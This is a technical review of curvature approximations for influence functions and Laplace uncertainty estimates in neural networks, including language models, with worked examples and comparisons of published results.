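A damping of 0.1 is tiny compared with the largest curvature, but it removes more than half of the predicted effect and lowers the marginal variance of weight 1 from 2.56 to 1.22. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that as λ grows without limit, the score becomes proportional to qᵀg, the inner product of the two gradients. This inner product, known as gradient similarity, does not use curvature.

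One reason to start from G rather than the Hessian is that damping can move a negative Hessian eigenvalue close to zero. With λ = 0.1, an eigenvalue of −0.09 becomes 0.01, and the inverse multiplies the component in that direction by 100.

The size of λ also depends on how a paper defines the loss. A damping of 0.1 for the average loss corresponds to 0.1 × N for the total loss, so values from different papers are not directly comparable.

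### Diagonals and blocks

The simplest approximation to H keeps only its diagonal, which can be inverted with one division per weight. This discards all coupling between weights, and that omission caused the errors in the three-weight example.

A block-diagonal approximation keeps the coupling within each layer and discards the coupling between layers, so each block can be inverted separately. The discarded part of G measures how similarly two layers move the network's outputs, so the approximation misses cases where a change in one layer could be offset by a change in another.

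Hong and colleagues review theoretical reasons to expect weak coupling between blocks. In a classifier with one hidden layer, part of the coupling contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is a predicted probability, so that part shrinks as the model grows confident. Another result, for untrained networks with at most one hidden layer, shows that coupling between blocks becomes small relative to the blocks themselves as the number of classes increases, which is encouraging for language models with large vocabularies. However, Hong and colleagues found that coupling between layers grew strongly with depth in the networks they trained.

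Blocks alone don't solve the storage problem, because the block for the 4,096 by 4,096 layer takes up a petabyte.

### Kronecker factors

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) compresses each block by using the structure of a layer's gradient. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training.

Let a be the list of inputs to a layer, with an extra 1 at the end for the bias. The layer multiplies a by its weight matrix W to get Wa, its outputs before any activation function. Let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to these outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ.

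The layer's block of the Fisher information contains the average product of two such gradients for every pair of weights. For the weight from i to j and the weight from k to l, the entry is

E[ai ak sj sl].

K-FAC assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients, so the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

E[ai ak sj sl] ≈ E[ai ak] · E[sj sl] = Aik Sjl.

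A is the average outer product of the inputs with themselves, and S is the same average for the output gradients, computed with labels drawn from the model. The Kronecker product A⊗S contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. Since A and S are averages over the N examples, the block for the total loss is N·A⊗S.

The inverse is easy because (A⊗S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹⊗S⁻¹. If V is a gradient arranged as a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, applying the inverse block to it gives

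(1/N) S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

This takes two ordinary matrix multiplications and never forms the large block.

The independence assumption can cause large errors. Suppose a weight's input and output gradient both equal 1 on the same 1% of examples and zero on the rest. The true average curvature is 0.01, because the squared product is 1 on 1% of examples. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared gradient and gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so its inverse is 100 times too large. Neurons that respond only to rare inputs, and affect the loss mainly when they respond, would produce this sort of error.

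EK-FAC, or eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, fixes part of the problem. The eigenvectors of A⊗S are products of an eigenvector of A and an eigenvector of S, and its eigenvalues are products of theirs. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared component of the gradient in that direction:

σu = E[(uᵀg)²],

where g is again a gradient computed with a label drawn from the model. In the example with one weight, this gives the correct 0.01. The measurement takes one more pass over the data, and storing the new eigenvalues brings the total for the large layer to about 50 million numbers.

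For a given set of eigenvectors, these eigenvalues minimize the squared error. But the eigenvectors may be wrong, since the true block need not have eigenvectors of this product form, and EK-FAC cannot represent any coupling that remains between its directions.

Convolution layers need further assumptions, because they apply the same weights at many positions in an image. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists two. The first is that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated, and the second is that their statistics are the same at every position. The first assumption is doubtful for most images, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

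### Projecting the gradients

K-FAC still requires the full gradient of every training example, and these gradients are too large to store for later queries. Random projection reduces each gradient to a short list of numbers. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published alongside the LDS, uses random projection, as does TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for language models.

The method multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P with k rows, where k is much smaller than the number of weights. This keeps inner products between gradients approximately the same on average. The curvature matrix of the shortened gradients is only k by k, which is small enough to invert directly. If k is 1,024 for the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, each gradient has about 16,000 times fewer entries and the matrix has about a million.

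A dense P for this layer would have 17 billion entries, so TrackStar instead multiplies the gradient matrix by a small random matrix on each side. Two 32 by 4,096 matrices would be enough to reduce the gradient to 1,024 numbers.

Preserving inner products between gradients does not preserve the influence score, because the score also contains an inverse. If the small matrix is PGPᵀ, the projected score is

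(Pq)ᵀ(PGPᵀ)⁻¹(Pg).

This is exactly the influence score of a network whose weights can move only along k random directions. If the weights have to move along a narrow valley to compensate for a missing example, a few random directions will probably not allow that movement. In the three-weight network, projecting onto (1, 1, 1) gives a predicted change of +0.01, and projecting onto (1, −1, 1) gives −0.05, while the full answer is −0.49. Keeping one direction out of three is extreme, but projecting a large layer to 1,024 numbers keeps a far smaller fraction of its directions.

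TrackStar departs from the original formula in other ways too. It uses an empirical Fisher as its curvature matrix and mixes in a second matrix, computed from the queries, to reduce the weight of directions that nearly all queries share. It also scales every gradient to the same length.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with K-FAC by merging the random matrices with the square roots of A⁻¹ and S⁻¹, since both act on the two sides of the gradient matrix. The merged version never forms the full corrected gradient, but it has to damp A and S separately and cannot use EK-FAC's eigenvalues, which do not split into one factor per side. Across four grammatical tests, its average precision was 54.1%, compared with 55.9% for applying K-FAC first and projecting afterwards.

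### Solving by iteration

Iterative solvers leave the matrix as it is and look for the vector x that satisfies (G + λI)x = q. This x is also the minimum of the quadratic

½xᵀ(G + λI)x − xᵀq,

so a solver can start from a guess and move downhill using only products of G with vectors. It needs to store only a few vectors and keeps all of the coupling, including the coupling between layers. The difficulty is the number of steps.

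Conjugate gradient chooses each step so that it does not undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic, it finishes in at most as many steps as there are weights, and often far fewer. However, its guarantees require the same matrix at every step, and for a large dataset each product with G takes a full pass over the data. If G is instead estimated from a different batch each time, later steps can undo earlier progress, and Wang and colleagues note that conjugate gradient tends to perform poorly as a result. The method also needs a quadratic with a minimum. When *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) applied it to the raw Hessian of a vision-language model, the solver repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early.

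LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used in 2017, is simpler and works with batches. Its update is

x ← x − α[(G + λI)x − q],

where α is a step size and each step estimates G from a new batch. This is gradient descent on the quadratic above. It is also a way of adding up the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …. LiSSA repeats the whole procedure several times and averages the results to reduce noise.

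Along an eigenvector with curvature σ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α(σ + λ). The step size must be small enough for the steepest direction, so progress in flat directions is slow. In the three-weight network with no damping, α can be at most about 0.2. Each step then reduces the error across the valley by 98%, but the error along the floor by only 1.6%. Reducing the error along the floor to 1% of its starting value takes nearly 290 steps, even though the curvatures in this network differ only by a factor of 62. Curvatures in real networks vary much more, and LiSSA can need thousands of steps for each query.

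Stopping after J steps has nearly the same effect as raising the damping by 1/(αJ). With α = 0.2 and ten steps, the extra damping is 0.5, and the solver recovers only about 15% of the answer along the low-curvature direction. A researcher who sets a small λ but stops early therefore in effect uses a much larger λ than intended. This may explain why LiSSA has done poorly in several public comparisons, sometimes worse than plain gradient similarity. Wang and colleagues describe these results as a puzzle, because LiSSA is designed to compute the quantity that EK-FAC only approximates.

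Wang and colleagues combine the two methods in ASTRA. Their solver multiplies each step by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC matrix, P:

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − q].

If P equaled G, every direction would converge at the same rate. Starting from zero with α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct its errors. The same EK-FAC matrix works for all queries, so the extra computation per query is a few hundred steps on small batches. A simpler P would help less. In the three-weight network, using the diagonal of H as P reduces the range of curvatures only from 62 to 39, because the diagonal omits the coupling that creates the valley.

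They tested ASTRA on small regression datasets, on image classifiers and on GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Measuring the true effects for GPT-2 alone took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, and its LDS was about 0.5 in many of them. The largest improvement was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where scores averaged over several trained networks reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. This fits the doubts about EK-FAC's extra assumptions for convolutions. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. A step size of 0.01 worked for it in all four settings where they compared convergence, whereas the best step size for the plain solver ranged from 0.01 to 1.

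They also tested which directions matter by using EK-FAC's eigenvectors to restrict the solution to directions above a given curvature, then recomputing the LDS on two image datasets. Discarding flatter directions lowered the LDS substantially. When the plain solver ran, the steep directions converged first, but the LDS kept rising while the flatter ones were still converging. The curves follow a single query in each dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect is consistent with the three-weight example. It is also evidence against heavy damping and against methods that keep only the steepest directions.

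| Method | Numbers stored for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | All coupling between weights |
| Full block | 2.8×10¹⁴ | Coupling between layers |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | Also any dependence between a layer's inputs and its output gradients |
| EK-FAC | 50 million | Coupling between layers, and between K-FAC's eigenvectors |
| Random projection to 1,024 numbers | About 1 million, plus 1,024 per example | All movement outside 1,024 random directions |
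| Iterative solver | A few vectors of 16.8 million | Nothing if it converges, flat directions if it stops early |

### Which approximation does the most damage

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of each approximation separately, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 of the 1,797 images in a dataset of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks had 1 to 8 layers with 16 to 128 units per layer, and were trained for 10, 100 or 1,000 epochs. They used tanh, a smooth activation function, so that the Gauss-Newton matrix would differ from the Hessian within layers as well as between them.

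For each setting, 50 networks with different random seeds were trained on each of 100 random halves of the training data, for a total of 5,000 networks. Averaging over the 50 seeds removes much of the training noise.

They compared the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. To measure the accuracy of an approximate inverse, they applied it to a training gradient v, multiplied the result by the true Hessian and checked how far the answer was from v. They ignored eigenvalues with absolute values below 10⁻⁴ (equivalent to about 0.16 for the total loss) instead of using damping, because damping could have affected the matrices differently.

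On both measures, the Hessian was best, the Gauss-Newton matrix was equal or slightly worse, and the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC followed in that order. More accurate inverses gave a higher LDS. The gaps were larger in deeper networks and smaller after long training, and width made little difference.

The table shows each step's contribution in eight-layer networks. The first number in each cell is the step's share of the total increase in matrix error between the Hessian and K-FAC, and the second is its share of the total loss in LDS.

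| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% / 71.6% | 2.6% / 19.4% | 0.04% / 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to blocks | 6.7% / 13.1% | 12.6% / 26.3% | 8.3% / 47.0% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% / −2.3% | 26.8% / 30.4% | 50.7% / 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% / 17.6% | 58.1% / 24.0% | 41.0% / 39.2% |

These percentages are shares of the LDS gap, not changes in the LDS itself. The paper's text describes the 71.6 as percentage points, but each column adds up to 100, apart from rounding. The 47% at 1,000 epochs is a large share of a small gap, because the five methods' scores had nearly converged by then. The −2.3% means EK-FAC scored slightly better than the full blocks after 10 epochs, an exception to the general order.

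Most of the matrix error comes from the Kronecker factors, and at 10 and 100 epochs the largest part comes from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which supports the eigenvalue correction. But matrix error is a poor guide to how much a step lowers the LDS. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G adds only 3.5% of the error but accounts for most of the LDS loss. The network still makes large errors at that stage, so the part of the Hessian that G leaves out has not yet shrunk. The mismatch also appears in four-layer networks trained for 100 epochs, where the same step contributes 0.17% of the error and 39.7% of the LDS loss.

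The two measures may disagree because squared error has no upper limit, whereas the LDS depends only on rankings and has a lower limit. If the first approximation already disturbs the ranking, later ones can add a lot of error without lowering the LDS much further. The error measure also uses training gradients, which may point in different directions from the query gradients that influence scores depend on.

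The experiment covers one small dataset and one simple type of network. Hong and colleagues did not vary the cutoff of 10⁻⁴ or compare it with damping, which matters for the comparison with larger models.

### Why curvature sometimes adds little in language models

More elaborate curvature estimates have shown less benefit in language models. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC and EK-FAC in a controlled test with GPT-2-type models. They scored each method by the share of its ten most influential sentences that contained the grammatical construction being tested. Average precision was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC, and in a smaller comparison the rank correlation between the two methods' influence scores was at least 0.97. Sindlinger and colleagues decided that EK-FAC's correction did not justify another pass over the data.

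In some cases, even removing the curvature matrix makes little difference. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jaburi and colleagues in which EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity, which omits the matrix, often matched after fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on bad career advice, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. They then retrained it without the 20% of examples with the highest influence, or without the 20% with the lowest. The gap in harmful answers between the two retrained models was only slightly larger with EK-FAC than with gradient similarity. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measured the effects of further training, and gradient similarity ranked above EK-FAC in one of its comparisons.

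Damping could account for part of the difference from the digit experiments. For the weight whose average curvature is 0.01 and which K-FAC estimates at 0.0001, the inverses without damping are 100 and 10,000. With a damping of λ = 0.1, they are 9.1 and 10.0, so the error shrinks from a factor of 100 to 10%. Both are close to 1/λ, the value that gradient similarity effectively uses for every direction. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* reports a clear example of this. It estimated curvature from a limited set of examples, which left most directions with no measured curvature. Applying the damped inverse hardly changed the direction of the query gradient (the alignment was 0.987, where 1 means no change).

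But damping can't be the whole explanation. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods in Sindlinger and colleagues' main experiments, so the curvature correction helped even though the exact eigenvalues were not important. Lowering damping from 0.1 to 0.01 also left K-FAC and EK-FAC within half a percentage point of each other.

The tests also differ. The LDS depends on the scores of all the examples, while finding ten relevant sentences or removing a fifth of the data only requires ranking the examples roughly correctly. In addition, several of the language-model studies scale gradients to the same length, which stops examples with unusually large gradients from dominating. Curvature correction can have a similar effect, so it may help less when gradients are already scaled.

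Approximating the inverse is only one source of error in influence estimates. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared influence estimates with 400 retrained models. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. SOURCE, which applies curvature estimates at several points during training, reached 0.387. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run and needs no inverse, reached 0.983. ASTRA's results suggest that a better inverse would close some of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC, but much of the gap probably exists because EK-FAC uses only the final weights.

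## How uncertain each weight is

The inverse curvature matrix contains a variance for every weight, and the Laplace approximation uses it to put error bars on weights and predictions. The error bars depend on the prior as well as the data, and in a large network most of the weight variance comes from the prior.

### From the loss to a Gaussian

Apart from a constant, the total loss L(θ) is the negative log of the posterior. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/τ for each weight adds ½τ‖θ‖² to the loss, which is ordinary weight decay. (For a weight decay of w on the averaged loss, τ = Nw.)

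At the minimum θ* the slope is zero, so the second-order expansion of the log posterior is

log p(θ | data) ≈ log p(θ* | data) − ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

p(θ | data) ∝ exp[−½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)],

which is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. The expansion also gives an estimate of p(data), the integral that has no exact formula. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, write it as

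log p(data) ≈ −L(θ*) − ½ log det(H/2π).

Researchers often choose τ by maximising this quantity, which requires a determinant but no inverse.

Most implementations replace the data's part of H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, so the covariance becomes (G + τI)⁻¹. Here τ is the precision of the prior, so raising it to stabilise the inversion, as one would with a damping term, also assumes a narrower prior.

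Along an eigenvector of G with curvature σ, the posterior variance is 1/(σ + τ). It is close to 1/σ where the data determine the weights well and close to 1/τ where they don't. Suppose a network has a million weights and one output, and trains on 1,000 examples. G then has rank at most 1,000, so at least 999,000 directions keep their prior variance of 1/τ.

The diagonal shortcut 1/Hii has a different problem, because it gives only the conditional variance. To let the other weights move, write h for the couplings between weight i and the rest, and M for the Hessian of the rest. The marginal variance is then

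[H⁻¹]ii = 1/(Hii − hᵀM⁻¹h).

The subtracted term is the curvature that the other weights can cancel by readjusting. It is never negative when M has only positive eigenvalues, so 1/Hii is never larger than the marginal variance. For weight 1 of the three-weight network, subtracting this term lowers the curvature from 4 to 4 − 1.9²/1 = 0.39 and raises the variance from 0.25 to 2.56.

### From weights to predictions

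A simple way to get error bars on a prediction is to draw weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw and look at the spread of the outputs. With K-FAC, drawing the weights takes little compute. If we ignore the prior and Z is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers, then N^(−½) S^(−½) Z A^(−½) is a random displacement of one layer's weights with the K-FAC covariance.

The alternative is to linearise the network around θ*. If q is the gradient of the output, a displacement δ changes the output by about qᵀδ. This is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is itself Gaussian, with variance

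qᵀH⁻¹q.

Statisticians call this the delta method. For an output that depends only on weight 2 of the three-weight network, q = (0, 1, 0) and the variance is 10.26, whereas the diagonal of H gives 1. The diagonal can also overstate the uncertainty of a prediction. For q = (2, 1, 0), which points roughly across the valley, the full matrix gives 1.03 and the diagonal gives 2, because the diagonal doesn't account for the tendency of errors in weights 1 and 2 to cancel in this output.

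The same formula works for anything computed from the network's outputs. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants to use a model of one-year survival to predict ten-year survival. Suppose the model has one weight, θ = 0.9, estimated from 100 patients, so its standard deviation is 0.03. Ten-year survival is θ¹⁰ = 0.35 and its slope with respect to θ is 10θ⁹ = 3.87, so its standard deviation is about 3.87 × 0.03 = 0.12. The linear approximation is imperfect, because raising θ by one standard deviation increases ten-year survival by 0.14, while lowering θ by the same amount reduces it by only 0.10.

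Schmitt and colleagues also connect this variance to the influence of training examples. Removing an example with gradient g changes the output by about qᵀH⁻¹g. Squaring these changes and adding them up over the training set gives

qᵀH⁻¹(Σ ggᵀ)H⁻¹q.

If the empirical Fisher Σ ggᵀ equals H, this equals qᵀH⁻¹q. A prediction is therefore uncertain when removing individual examples would change it a lot. This interpretation doesn't need a prior or a posterior, so it can still hold when the Bayesian assumptions fail.

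In their experiments, Schmitt and colleagues use only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. This requires storing one extra number per weight and computing one gradient per prediction, while an ensemble of K networks requires K times the training and K evaluations. For quantities derived from the weather model GraphCast, such as rainfall and wind power, the uncertainty estimates were about as good as an ensemble's. This result is encouraging for predictions, but the diagonal ignores coupling between weights, and the empirical Fisher can be far too small for a network that fits its labels closely.

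Classification needs one more step, because the Gaussian describes the logits (the scores before the network converts them to probabilities). With two classes, a standard approximation divides the mean logit μ by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the logit's variance. A logit of 3 gives a probability of 95%, which drops to 80% if the variance is 9. The division never changes the logit's sign, so it can correct overconfidence but can't change the predicted class.

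With more classes, the average of a softmax over Gaussian logits has no exact formula, and sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid or normal curve for each class and then normalises, so that the average for each class can be computed in closed form. On image datasets up to the size of ImageNet, this method gave better uncertainty estimates than sampling with a softmax.

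### Why sampled weights underfit

In practice, sampling often does much worse than linearising, even though it looks more faithful because it uses the real network. A network with two weights shows why.

Let the output be w₁w₂x, and suppose there are many training examples with x = 1 and label 1. The trained weights are very close to 1 and 1. The data fix the product of the weights but not how they share it, so G has no curvature along (1, −1). With τ = 1, the Laplace approximation gives that direction a variance of 1. A typical sample is (1 + t, 1 − t), where t² averages 0.5, and its output is

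(1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t².

The average output is therefore about 0.5 on examples that the trained network fits almost perfectly. The weights that fit the data lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the Gaussian spreads its samples along a straight line that leaves the curve. A real network has many such directions, so the errors can add up.

The linearised output is 1 + t − t = 1, which is correct because the samples come from the linearised network's exact posterior. That posterior is the Gaussian with covariance (G + τI)⁻¹, since G is the exact Hessian of the linearised network under squared error. Running the samples through the original network combines its predictions with the linearised network's posterior.

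Weber and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small network fitted to a noisy sine curve. They used four ways of setting the prior and noise levels, and measured the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Curvature | Linearised | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, all weights | 0.51–1.44 | 2.12–4.36 |
| Leading eigenvectors plus prior | 0.50–1.38 | 2.39–2.87 |
| Diagonal | 0.77–2.58 | 1.02–2.54 |
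| Full matrix, last layer only | 0.45–1.53 | 0.54–1.83 |

Linearising helps most with the full matrix and only a little with the diagonal. This is probably because the diagonal gives conditional variances, which are too small, so its samples stay close to θ* and partly avoid underfitting. This result comes from one toy problem, which Weber and colleagues meant as a demonstration of their software, but results on image classifiers agree.

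*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks with sampled Laplace weights classified 15% of handwritten digits correctly, while the linearised version classified 93%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 72% and 86%. The paper also tests a method that keeps the original network and changes how the weights are sampled. It takes many small random steps and recomputes the curvature after each one, so the samples can follow curves such as w₁w₂ = 1. This method reached 99% on the digits and 91% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the straight-line Gaussian causes much of the underfitting.

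### Treating only some weights as uncertain

K-FAC can cover every weight, but many methods treat most of the network as fixed. Last-layer Laplace applies the Gaussian only to the final layer's weights. The output is linear in those weights, so sampling and linearising give the same result and underfitting isn't a problem. However, the method leaves out uncertainty about the features that earlier layers compute.

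*Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (Raha, Khare and Patra, 2026) proves that, averaged over inputs, every method of this kind gives a lower predictive variance than the full linearised Laplace approximation. Adding weights to the subset can only reduce the gap. Leaving a weight out holds it at its trained value, so the result extends the difference between conditional and marginal variance from single weights to groups.

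Gradient-Laplace, one of the two proposed ways of choosing k weights, takes those with the largest average squared output gradient, s. If the weights are uncoupled and the noise has unit variance, a weight contributes about s/(Ns + τ) to the average predictive variance. This contribution increases with s, so the most sensitive weights contribute most, even though the data determine them best.

Greedy-Laplace starts from the best 2k weights by that measure. It repeatedly selects the weight with the largest diagonal entry in the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance), then removes from the remaining entries whatever the selected weight already accounts for. A large precision entry means a small conditional variance, although Raha and colleagues describe the method as keeping the most variable weights. The procedure makes more sense as a search for weights that affect the output in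 different ways. In the three-weight network, it picks weight 1 first. The entry for weight 2 then falls from 1 to about 0.1, because weight 2 moves the outputs in nearly the same way as weight 1. The method therefore picks weight 3 second and leaves out weight 2, which has the largest marginal variance of the three.

Both methods did better than subsets chosen by diagonal entries or by layer in tests of interval coverage and of decisions under uncertainty. The methods are useful for predictions but don't show which weights are uncertain.

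In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) restrict the Gaussian to a few directions that each combine many weights. They add directions, starting with those of highest curvature, until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of some held-out data. On a regression problem with 2,701 weights, the ordinary posterior needed 31 directions with 50 training examples and 43 with 1,000. When they replaced the summed loss with the averaged loss, two directions were enough in both cases.

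The difference follows from the choice of directions. The data determine the steepest directions best, so the posterior has the least variance there, and restricting it to those directions removes most of the uncertainty. Averaging the loss divides the curvature by N, which raises those variances by up to a factor of N. The resulting intervals can have the right width, but they no longer shrink as the dataset grows, so they can't show how tightly the data constrain the weights. Edeling and Coveney describe the two versions as different posteriors.

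Linearising didn't solve the problem for the ordinary posterior. Even with 50 directions, nominal 95% intervals covered only about 75% of the held-out data with 100 training examples and 40% with 1,000. With the averaged loss, sampling can also make a network's output worse. Edeling and Coveney applied this loss to a network that writes molecules as strings of characters. With its trained weights, the network produced 8,692 valid molecules out of 10,000. Sampling along one direction reduced this to 6,863, and along three directions to 4,435.

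### Variances from the training run

Two other methods estimate variances during training, without inverting a matrix afterwards. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) keeps training at a fairly high learning rate and saves the weights at intervals. It then fits a Gaussian to the saved weights, using each weight's variance and a low-rank estimate of how the weights vary together. All the weights move during training, so each weight's spread resembles a marginal variance, but its size depends on the optimizer.

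Near a minimum, gradient steps of size η with noise variance c give the weights a variance of about ηc/(2σ) along a direction with curvature σ. The posterior variance, ignoring the prior, is 1/σ, so the two agree only if ηc = 2. If the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, as theory predicts for some well-fitted models, the variance from the gradient steps is the same in every direction and doesn't show which weights the data determine. SWAG can still give useful predictions, but its variances need calibration before they can be treated as posterior variances.

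IVON (improved variational online Newton) learns a mean and a variance for each weight. At every step, it draws weights from the current Gaussian and computes the gradient at those weights. Multiplying a weight's gradient by its displacement from its mean, then dividing by its variance, gives an unbiased estimate of the average curvature Hii over the Gaussian, so IVON doesn't need second derivatives. The learned variance settles near 1 divided by this average curvature.

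IVON has an advantage over a Laplace approximation because it computes the training loss at sampled weights, which directly penalises draws that fit badly. In the two-weight example, IVON would shrink both variances to about 1/N and avoid the underfitting. But these are again conditional variances. In the three-weight network, where the curvature is constant, IVON would learn variances of 0.25, 1 and 1.

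| Method | What it treats as uncertain | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC Laplace | All weights, with no coupling between layers | Two small matrices per layer |
| Last-layer Laplace | The final layer | One curvature block |
| Gradient-Laplace, Greedy-Laplace | k chosen weights | About Nk² operations, plus inverting a k × k matrix |
| Low-dimensional subspace | A few steep directions | Repeated products with G |
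| Delta method with a diagonal | All weights, with no coupling | One gradient per prediction |
| SWAG | All weights, with low-rank coupling | Extra training and saved weights |
| IVON | All weights, with no coupling | One extra number per weight during training |

### Language models

Fine-tuning often makes a language model overconfident. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Laplace-LoRA applies a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights alone and chooses the prior by maximising the estimate of p(data). According to Edeling and Coveney, Laplace-LoRA improves the model's calibration and lowers its negative log-likelihood. Because Laplace-LoRA treats the original model as certain, the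 result of Raha and colleagues also applies to it. Its error bars cover only what the fine-tuning data left undetermined.

Developers rarely publish the training data needed to compute the curvature for a model's original weights. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) therefore replaces the entire covariance with a constant times the identity matrix. Up to that constant, the delta formula then reduces to ‖q‖², where q is the gradient of the predicted probability. Computing ‖q‖² takes one backward pass and no training data.

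They also argue that curvature estimated from the wrong data can be worse than no curvature. They fine-tuned a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, then estimated the final layer's curvature from posts in one group of topics at a time. Each estimate understated the uncertainty for its own topics. Its rank correlation with a reference from all the topics was between 0.920 and 0.962, compared with 0.979 for the prior's identity matrix, which contains no curvature. However, the comparison favours the identity matrix because each estimate used 200 posts for 15,380 weights, so even the pooled reference equalled the identity matrix in most directions.

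They also argue that damping dominates in large networks, which makes the damped inverse nearly proportional to the identity. This is true of most directions but not of the steep ones. The training outputs change along the steep directions, so familiar inputs tend to have gradients there. In the three-weight network, q = (2, 1, 0) has a larger squared length than q = (0, 1, 0) (5 against 1) but a smaller true variance (1.03 against 10.26), so ranking them by gradient norm gives the wrong order.

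Grünefeld and colleagues tested the approximation against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small problems. On six classification tasks, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. The Laplace approximation did little better on the binary tasks where they compared it, reaching 0.46 on the hardest one. Both methods linearise the network, and on these tasks that may cause more error than ignoring the curvature does. The curvature clearly mattered on a nonlinear regression task, where Laplace reached a correlation of 0.97 and the gradient norm reached 0.81.

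Accuracy also varied with network size, from high for the smallest networks to lower for medium ones, then back up to 0.87 at about a million weights. A further test went up to about 100 million weights, but its reference method ignored coupling, which makes agreement with the identity easier. The language models in the study have from one billion to ten billion or more weights, so applying the approximation to them is an extrapolation.

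The practical test was whether uncertainty could predict wrong answers from four language models. Each score below is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Measure | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
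| p(1 − p), from the output probability p alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The combination was the best method on TruthfulQA and ran 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives. But most of its performance comes from p(1 − p), which needs no gradient or weight uncertainty. A model can be confidently wrong about a fact without its weights being uncertain, which may explain the near-chance result on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues also trained a classifier on the scores of three models and applied it to the fourth. It did no better than chance, because the unknown scale of the covariance differs between models. They conclude that the method isn't yet reliable enough to assess individual answers.

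### What the variance of one weight means

If we add a ReLU to the two-weight network, its output becomes w₂·max(0, w₁x). Multiplying w₁ by a positive number a and dividing w₂ by a leaves every output unchanged. The same is true of whole ReLU layers if we also multiply the first layer's biases by a.

The change is θ → Dθ, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries a for first-layer weights and 1/a for weights in the next layer. By the chain rule, a gradient g becomes D⁻¹g and the Hessian H of the data loss becomes D⁻¹HD⁻¹, so the inverse Hessian, where it exists, becomes DH⁻¹D. Every first-layer variance is then a² times as large, although the network computes the same function. With a = 10, the first-layer standard deviations are ten times as large.

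Other quantities survive the change:

- The saliency ½Hii·wi² stays the same because Hii shrinks by a² and wi² grows by a².
- The saliency with readjustment, wi²/(2[H⁻¹]ii), stays the same because both parts grow by a².
- The undamped influence qᵀH⁻¹g becomes (qᵀD⁻¹)(DH⁻¹D)(D⁻¹g), and every D cancels.

Raw Fisher values do change, shrinking by a factor of a² in the first layer and growing by the same factor in the next. Damped scores change because D⁻¹HD⁻¹ + λI isn't a rescaled version of H + λI. The table shows the effect for one training example with x = 1 and label 1.

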